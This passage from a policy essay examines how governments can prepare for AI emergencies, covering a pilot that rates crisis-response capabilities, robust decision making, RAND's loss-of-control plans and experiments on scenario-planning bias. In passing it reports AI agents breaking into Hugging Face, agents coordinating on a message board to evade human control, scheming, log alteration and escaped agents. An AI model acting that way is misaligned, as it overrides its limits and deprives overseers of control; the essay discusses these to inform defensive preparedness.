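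The gap affected what the country could do. The influenza scenario assumed that huge numbers of people would fall ill, so it gave officials little reason to plan how to stop the disease. The other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak while it was small. Neither required contact tracing for a whole population, and a government is unlikely to build a capability that none of its scenarios requires. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the "UK prepared for the wrong pandemic".

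Influenza was sensibly ranked first, and the inquiry still considers it the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to treat the most likely crisis as representative of all the others. The inquiry concluded that officials should give less weight to likelihood and plan for a representative range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat until August 2020, replied that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Anyone who proposes planning for dozens of AI crises has to answer the same objection.

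Britain's current method would probably miss an AI crisis too. Mengesha and colleagues report that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in any given year. The risk register also treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, not as a possible emergency in its own right.

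A large set of scenarios can still lack variety. In the mid-2000s, the United States derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If planners score each capability by how many scenarios call for it, one that helps only against terrorists can score up to 12, while one that helps only in the other emergencies can score at most three. The same scenarios continued to shape the list long after the main threats had changed.

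### How the pilot chose its crises

To avoid a lopsided set, Mengesha and colleagues decided in advance how their crises should differ. They chose four threat classes and, for each class, three axes with two possible values each. Each class therefore has eight combinations (2³), so the design calls for 32 crises.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A few hold the AI capability, or many do | The harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not improved itself recursively |
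| Concentration of power | Somebody intends the outcome, or nobody does | The actor is or is not authorised to use the AI this way | The AI acts alone, or a person approves its actions |
| AI and biology | Somebody intends the outcome, or nobody does | The actor is or is not authorised | A few hold the capability, or many do |
| AI and cyber | Somebody intends the outcome, or nobody does | A few hold the capability, or many do | The AI acts alone, or a person approves its actions |

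The researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. The full matrix has 28 crises rather than 32, and a comparison with the British government's scenarios has 29.

Fixing the axes first is useful because planners then have to fill in combinations they might not have thought of. All nine of SaferAI's cyberattack models have a human attacker. In the pilot, half of the cyber combinations are crises that nobody intends, and in some of those the AI acts alone, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The pilot appeared after that incident, so this was not a prediction, but a team using the same axes a year earlier would have had to consider something similar.

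### Rating what a government can do

The researchers define each capability as an action on a target, such as containing AI models or verifying computing power. This gave them a list of 65. To rate one in a particular crisis, they first answer three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- Applicable: does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
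- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They then score effectiveness and externalities, the harm done by the response itself, from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities range from using only money and effort to causing damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. They also rate the severity of each crisis as national, globally catastrophic or existential.

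A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of crises in which it meets that rule's conditions.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 |
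| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in existential crises |

The next table applies two of these rules to invented ratings. In each cell, the first number is effectiveness and the second is externalities.

| Capability | An AI agent escapes to rented servers | A company uses AI to seize power | Terrorists release an AI-designed virus | Criminals attack hospitals with AI | No-regret | Decisive-only |
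|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cut off access to an AI model | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Disconnect data centres | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | Not needed | Not needed | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Putting one agency in charge is the best no-regret choice because it helps a little in every crisis, but it never resolves one, so it scores zero under the decisive-only rule. Cutting off a model could stop an escaped agent, but it does almost nothing once a virus is spreading, and it does severe harm in the fourth crisis if hospitals depend on the same model.

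Disconnecting data centres fails both rules because it would do so much damage. However, the load-bearing and worst-case rules ignore externalities. If the escaped agent threatened human survival and nothing else could stop it, the worst-case rule would favour disconnecting the data centres. A government that adopts the worst-case rule should say that it accepts very harmful responses.

### What the ratings suggest

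So far, Mengesha and colleagues have rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, at most twice for each capability, and say they consider the resulting ranking tentative.

Four of the five rules produced much the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries first almost every time. Under the fifth, the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of crises (one in 28), while containing AI systems already in use rose to 32% (nine). Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds in a larger study, a government could start preparing before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

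Overlap between the rules weakens that conclusion. The four rules that agreed all require an effectiveness of at least 2. Any crisis that counts under do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and any that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. The only rule that requires higher effectiveness gave a different order. A minister who wants broad usefulness and one who wants to be able to stop a disaster would therefore still disagree about what to fund.

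The crises differed greatly in how many capabilities they needed. Some loss-of-control crises needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, while biological crises needed few. In one crisis, about winning the race to AGI, no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues think that either their list is missing a capability or an emergency response can't solve this problem.

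The researchers infer from the loss-of-control result that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". The worry is reasonable, because if 12 independent measures each had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. But the pilot probably exaggerates how many capabilities are indispensable. It also counts a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so one indispensable step at the end of a chain can make every earlier step indispensable. And at least four of the 13 capabilities were forms of containment, which suit a runaway AI better than an outbreak. If the researchers had started with vaccines and hospital beds, biology might have looked like the demanding class.

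Existing institutions seemed to cope better with biological and cyber crises. For each class of crisis, the researchers compared the capabilities needed with those a government could improvise, and put the shortfall at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. This is plausible, since countries have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres but no agency responsible for regaining control of an AI system. The figure for biology may still be too low. British risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when the Covid inquiry asked for it.

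The pilot describes what a government would need in a crisis, but not what any particular government already has. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) have proposed indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI risks and its capacity to cope and adapt, which could fill this gap. The ratings also leave out the cost of building each capability, so two capabilities can be rated equally useful even if one costs a hundred times as much as the other.

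The advice that depends least on the numbers is to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which contacts officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps take few resources, but governments tend to neglect such work because, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains, whoever funds better coordination bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. The same neglect weakens if-then commitments, since a developer can tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold when the government has no plan for responding.

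A full study would cross 65 capabilities with 28 crises, giving 1,820 pairs with five ratings each. At five minutes a pair (an invented figure), one expert would need about 150 hours, or four working weeks, and the results would be worth little without several experts. That is too much work for an overstretched secretariat to repeat every few months, but it is small compared with the damage from a badly handled emergency. Mengesha and colleagues have tried using language models as raters, and say that researchers must first check the models' ratings against those of experts.

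### Robust decision making

The pilot takes its principles from robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003. The full method uses a computer model:

1. Planners list the uncertain factors, the available policies and what would count as success, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run a policy through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. This is exploratory modelling, because no single run is a forecast.
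3. They search the results for conditions that most of the failures share.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.
5. For the failures that remain, they choose signposts and agree on what to do if one appears.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a developer restricts a new model that can find flaws in hospital software, and the government wants hospitals to repair those flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. The downloadable model could appear after one to 18 months, and repairs could take one to 12 months. Counting in whole months gives 216 possible futures. The plan fails in the 66 futures where repairs take longer than the model takes to appear. In 51 of those, the model appears within six months.

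The government therefore pays for repair teams that halve the repair time. The plan now fails in only 30 futures, all with a delay of five months or less. If faster repairs would cost too much, the government can set a signpost that requires hospitals to also separate their networks and practise restoring backups whenever the delay is five months or less. The Government Office for Science put the delay at about three months in June 2026, so the hospitals would have to start immediately.

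Planners have used the broader approach of monitoring and adapting in American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. For AI, researchers have tried only parts of it. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues includes a varied set of crises and a rating of responses, but it has no simulation and does not specify when a government should act. The closest thing to the simulation step is probably Barnett and colleagues' search through combinations of policies, which used a language model's judgement instead of a model of the world.

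*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends testing regulations on simulated companies and users before adopting them. But nobody has a model of how AI companies and governments react to one another that is as good as the well-tested river models flood planners use. Simulation therefore seems most promising for narrow questions where the mechanics are fairly clear, such as whether repairs can keep ahead of attackers.

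Signposts for AI are also mostly still proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, suggests seven warning signs. One of them, manipulation, includes AI systems coordinating to evade human control, and five months later OpenAI's agents did much the same on their message board. Another is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. Scheming is a poor signpost by itself, because a system that schemes well looks just like one that isn't scheming. Officials would do better to watch for behaviour that leaves traces, such as altering logs or using unapproved channels between agents. They also need signs that appear early enough for a response, and these are hard to get if companies and governments keep the evidence secret.

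### RAND's plan for loss of control

Other researchers have studied a single class of crisis in more depth. In October 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued for a loss-of-control response plan and outlined one. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's "robot insurgency" exercises had wanted such a plan in place before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues correctly object that RAND's plan does not address the other threats, but a plan for one threat can specify who acts and when, which a matrix of ratings cannot.

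An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), shows why that detail matters. It divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, and finds problems with all three. Experts disagree about which AI abilities could lead to loss of control, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Companies have no clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection may not hold an advanced AI system, and containment may fail if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and regular drills.

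The pilot's researchers rated each capability as if the government already had it and could use it, so a high score for containing AI systems means that containment would be very useful if it worked. Somani and colleagues doubt that current methods would work. A government that funded the highest-rated capabilities without funding research into containment methods could end up with an agency that has the legal power to contain an AI system but no technical means of doing so.

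A later proposal, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), leads to different advice for the worst cases. It separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. For the second kind, it urges governments to invest now in resilience, so that an AI system has far fewer things to attack. In the pilot, existential crises required only four capabilities that global catastrophes did not: containment of computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. (The researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyber crises, so this list could shrink.) Those four are a sensible precaution if people can still regain control in the worst crises. Otherwise, the money would be better spent beforehand on measures such as isolated hospital networks and power stations that can run without the internet.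 Since nobody knows which is true, governments have good reason to put some money into resilience. It helps in both cases, because a system with less to attack is also easier to contain.

### Do the axes bring the planner's bias back?

The pilot's researchers avoid probabilities because they distrust predictions, but they still had to choose the four classes and the axes. They used six axes in total, three per class. Three axes can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so even with the same four classes they could have built 160,000 different sets (20^4). Their biology crises, for example, do not vary by whether the AI acts alone, so a planner could plan for all eight without considering an AI agent that orders its own laboratory supplies.

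These choices work much like probabilities. In the full design, each class supplies eight of the 32 crises, so a capability needed only in loss-of-control crises can never score above 25%, however likely or severe loss of control is. A team that split cyber into two classes would double cyber's influence. Similarly, the policy that minimax regret selects depends on which futures are listed.

Preferring severe scenarios also skews the set away from slow AI progress. Mengesha and colleagues compared their crises with the British government's five scenarios for 2030. Every crisis could occur in at least two of those scenarios, which they take as a sign that the British government can't dismiss the crises as outside its own range of futures. But most of the crises fitted the Take-Off scenario and only 14% fitted Slow Burn. This is a reason for caution, because a government that expects slow progress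 would be preparing largely for crises that don't fit the future it expects.

The researchers accept that their choices introduce bias and argue that declared bias is better than hidden bias. Readers can see that the biology class has no axis for autonomy, whereas the influenza scenario's omissions became clear only in a pandemic. This is a fair defence of publishing the axes, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold with different ones. In the pilot, crises within the same class differed about as much as crises in different classes, which the researchers read as evidence that the axes matter more than the classes. If so, different axes could change the ranking considerably.

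Full robust decision making is less exposed to this problem, at least when planners use it to find weaknesses. In the hospital example, the original plan fails in 31% of futures if planners consider delays of up to 18 months, but in 58% if they consider only delays of up to nine months. Neither figure is a probability, and a planner could make the plan look good or bad by changing the range. But the government needs to know when the plan fails, and with either range it fails when the delay is short. Planners can still miss a factor entirely, such as hospital equipment that can't be repaired.

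The pilot's ranking needs a stronger check, which would take fairly little work. A second team, ideally from another country and with different worries about AI, could choose its own classes and axes without seeing the first set, then rate the same 13 capabilities. If mobilising institutions and acting with other countries came top again, a government could fund them with more confidence. If containment moved up or down sharply, officials would know that its rank had depended on who drew up the list.

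## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Officials who spend a day working through AI crisis scenarios may come to think those crises more likely, even without new information about the odds. They may also become less sure of the future they had expected. Psychologists and management researchers have looked for both effects since the early 1980s, mostly among students, forecasters and managers.

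### A story that seems likelier than its ending

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The more detailed scenario cannot be more likely, because an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood, but the students gave it a higher probability.

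Tversky and Kahneman then put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either the event alone or the event with a cause. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means).

| Who answered | Event | Event alone | Cause added | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
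| Students | A flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. For example, a break in relations would be fairly likely if Russia invaded Poland, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both events happen. The many steps in *AI 2027* can make its ending feel more likely in the same way.

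No single forecaster gave both answers, which is a partial defence of their judgement. People who read about Poland were reminded of a cause that the others may have overlooked, so 0.47% could be a sensible estimate and 0.14% could be too low. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong.

In other tests, people saw both options together and still made the mistake. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, so that the age no longer helped explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

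The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that errors like these can disappear when people think in frequencies, such as how many men out of 100 (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). This is useful, but harder to do for a one-off event like the first loss of control of an AI system, because there is no group of 100 to picture.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a scenario follows a single chain of events. If a plan needs all ten of its safeguards to work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). One story is enough to describe success, but the 40% chance of failure is spread over many stories, each unlikely. Hopeful scenarios such as Plan A can therefore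 mislead readers as easily as frightening ones.

### Experiments with students

Scenario planners often say that their method reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993) tested this in *Multiple scenario development* by having business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. But when Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology students forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades, those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not.

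*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) offers two possible explanations for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the questions for longer. His students also knew more about their subject than the psychology students did about theirs.

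Even if scenarios do widen people's ranges, this helps only when the ranges were too narrow. Wider ranges would have helped the people who forecast AI companies' revenue for 2025, but some ranges for benchmarks were already wide enough.

Reading contrasting scenarios together can also distort how people judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. A forecast based on one scenario should not depend on which others the reader has seen. Someone who reads the British government's Slow Burn scenario next to Take-Off may therefore imagine that AI in Slow Burn is weak, even though the scenario describes it as much more capable than the AI of mid-2026.

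*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a filter that "stops 90% of attacks" but reject one that "lets through 10%". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just worked hard on a decision have a reason to rate it highly.

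In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had participants play a business game over several rounds in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Those who imagined several scenarios were more willing to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, mainly because they came to believe in a new one. The size of the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. The study measured what people did, which is better evidence than self-ratings, but the game always rewarded switching. A version in which the old strategy stays right is needed to check whether scenarios also make people abandon good plans.

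### Transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experienced people making judgements that mattered to their work. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies, where invited company executives, government planners and other experts advised on 30 years of investment in roads, railways and ports. The experts answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop. In the morning, each expert worked on one scenario and judged the investments under that scenario. In the afternoon, they heard how groups with other scenarios had judged the same investments.

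| Agency | Measure | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | Recommendations given with the highest certainty | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency | Choices of the least flexible strategy (specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency | Choices of the two most flexible strategies | 20% | 34% |

Average confidence hardly changed, which contradicts the findings of Schoemaker and those of Kuhn and Sniezek. But experts at the state department changed 55% of their individual judgements, and those at the port changed 69%, with some becoming more confident and others less.

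The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. At the port, after the morning session, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed just over a third of their judgements, while the group as a whole changed 71%.

None of the workshops had a control group, and people who answer the same questionnaire twice will change some answers anyway. Carelessness can't easily explain why the changes were in line with the scenarios, but a wish to be consistent might, because the experts had just voted on each investment in front of their colleagues. The shift towards flexible strategies is less certain than it looks, because the 351 recommendations came from only 27 people and the questionnaire indicated which strategies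 were more flexible.

A ministry that shows its staff only the Take-Off scenario should expect them to favour AI policies that help in that scenario, and they may not notice that the choice of scenario influenced them. Showing them several scenarios reduces this problem but does not remove it because, as Montgomery and Nelson point out, decision-makers often fix on one scenario in a set.

Scenario writers are also open to influence. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates received real but one-sided information about the business environment before developing scenarios. This information could dramatically change the scenarios they produced. An alarming opening talk at an AI workshop could have the same effect.

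### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, tested scenarios on some of those experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to imagine many ways Canada might break up and many possible futures for Japan's economy. The outcomes for each country were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. According to Econlib (2006), they added up to roughly that before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

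Tetlock's explanation is that an expert who follows one story in detail, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta drifting towards the United States, finds it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. The expert raises the probability of each outcome while thinking about it, without having to lower the probabilities of the others. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse, and that probabilities rose more for imagined changes than for the continuation of present conditions.

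An invented example about AI in 2030 shows how this can harm accuracy. An expert gives probabilities for four outcomes before and after a workshop. The last column shows the figures from after the workshop divided by 1.58 so that they add up to 100%.

| | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Progress continues | 55% | 58% | 37% |
| Takeoff, with people in control | 10% | 32% | 20% |
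| Takeoff, with loss of control | 5% | 28% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |
| Brier score if progress continues | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Brier score if people lose control | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* defines the Brier score as the sum of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. If progress continues, the expert's original score is 0.3² + 0.45² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 0.31.

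Rescaling makes the probabilities consistent but does not undo all the harm. If progress continues, the rescaled forecast scores slightly worse than the one that added up to 158%, because rescaling lowers the probability given to what happened. If the original probabilities were right, the average score over many such forecasts would worsen from 0.60 before the workshop to 0.71 after it, and rescaling would improve it only to 0.66.

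The change could also affect spending. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a £100 million loss, but only if people lose control. Its expected value would be £5 million under the expert's first estimate, £28 million under the second and £18 million after rescaling, even though the workshop may have produced no new evidence.

Tetlock called experts who explain events with one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views "foxes". Foxes usually forecast better, but in the scenario exercises they inflated their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, especially on subjects they specialised in. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the strange scenarios. When Tetlock showed the experts that their probabilities were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative odds they had formed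 during the exercise, much as in the rescaled column.

The evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy is weaker. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte's review calls the evidence limited. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would worsen the experts' scores. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 would probably have improved their scores. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, but two topics are too few to show how scenarios affect accuracy in general.

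Scenario exercises about the past had one clear benefit. They partly corrected people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were.

### Correcting one error and causing another

Schoemaker found that scenarios made people less sure of their forecasts, while Tetlock found that they made people overestimate the probability of unlikely events. These effects are compatible, because an expert who assigns more probability to unusual futures must assign less to the expected one to stay consistent. Whether this improves the expert's judgement depends on the probabilities they started with.

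A scenario exercise that corrects an overconfident expert can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. Suppose a certain kind of expected future arrives 70% of the time. The exercise lowers an overconfident expert's estimate from 95% to 75%, cutting the error from 25 points to five, but it also lowers a colleague's correct estimate of 70% to 50%, creating an error of 20 points. This fits the account of Schoemaker, who thought scenarios helped psychologically by using one set of biases, including the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. The exercise can overcorrect because nothing in the method makes the two biases cancel exactly.

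The form of the question probably also matters. When people widen a range for a single quantity, the probabilities inside and outside the range still add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts gave each outcome a separate probability, so all the probabilities could rise at once. Sets of AI scenarios usually lead people to make separate judgements like these, because people read and discuss one scenario at a time.

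This suggests that a team that has planned for only one AI future for years has the most to gain from a scenario exercise. If a team already takes many futures seriously, it needs help deciding between them, and more scenarios may make that harder.

### What a user of scenarios can do

The simplest precaution is to write down probabilities before the exercise. Anyone who wants to change a probability afterwards should be able to name what they learned from the scenario, such as a route to harm they had overlooked. If their only reason is that the story felt convincing, they should keep the original one.

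Checking totals is more useful as a prompt for discussion than as arithmetic. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance to the hospital attack described at the start. After a workshop, its members give 14% to an attack with a downloaded model, 9% to one with a stolen model and 12% to one by a criminal who gets past a developer's vetting. If the routes don't overlap, these estimates add up to 35%. The panel should raise the 20% if the workshop revealed a route it had missed, and otherwise lower the estimates for the separate routes. It also has to leave some probability for routes that nobody named.

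*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Poland experiment, advises readers to notice every "and" in a prediction and cut its probability substantially, by at least a factor of four in the Poland case. The habit is sound, but no fixed factor suits every prediction, since the added cause in Tversky and Kahneman's three examples raised estimates by factors of 1.4, 1.6 and 3.4. Asking how likely the added event is, given the rest of the story, gives a better correction.

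Analysts also need to record plausibility and likelihood separately, since an unlikely scenario can still reveal a weakness in a stress test. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, proposes a way to do this, developed at RAND and Metaculus. Analysts break each scenario into its drivers and the signals that would show it developing, then turn the signals into questions with clear answers. Forecasters give probabilities for these questions, and analysts feed the results back into the scenarios. For the hospital, one question might be whether an open-weight model will match the best closed one within three months of its release. Forecasters can be scored on a question like this, which isn't possible with a whole scenario.

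Some evidence suggests that people can learn these habits. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that Tetlock helped lead, volunteers received less than an hour of training a year in either probability or scenario development. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario training covered best and worst cases but also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that a training module of about an hour had improved forecasts by about 10%. Lessons in probability may explain some or all of that improvement.

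### From students and roads to AI policy

Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed", and very little of it comes from policymakers. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgement, all of them with students. A field study had linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because strong companies are more likely to use it.

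Findings about errors in basic reasoning probably carry over best to AI scenarios. The conjunction fallacy appeared among students and professional forecasters, on subjects from heart attacks to diplomacy, and there is little reason to expect officials to avoid it. Experiments on students may understate the problem, because Tetlock's specialists inflated their probabilities more than people with only general knowledge did. AI scenarios are also more likely to frighten people than plans for a port or a railway, and Montgomery and Nelson warn that fear leads people to confuse what is possible with what is probable.

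Benefits to decisions carry over less reliably to AI policy. The researchers designed the business game so that changing strategy was the right answer. A government may wait years to find out whether an AI policy worked, and even then it won't know what another policy would have done. The transport workshops are closer to AI policy because they involved real experts and long horizons, but AI companies and rival governments, unlike ports and roads, change their behaviour in response to a plan.

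One-day experiments may also miss benefits that take longer to appear. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that organisations get the full benefit only when they use scenarios continually and link them to their other processes. That is plausible, but it makes the method harder to test, because supporters can always blame a failed exercise on poor follow-up. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, describes a pressing need for evidence that foresight tools work.

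Governments could supply some of that evidence cheaply. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, but a government could include every official in an AI workshop and still have a control group. Each official would answer the same set of forecasting questions once, with a randomly chosen half answering before the workshop and the rest at the end. If the questions covered the following year, the organisers could then score both groups and see whether the workshop had made officials' forecasts more accurate or had only made officials more worried.
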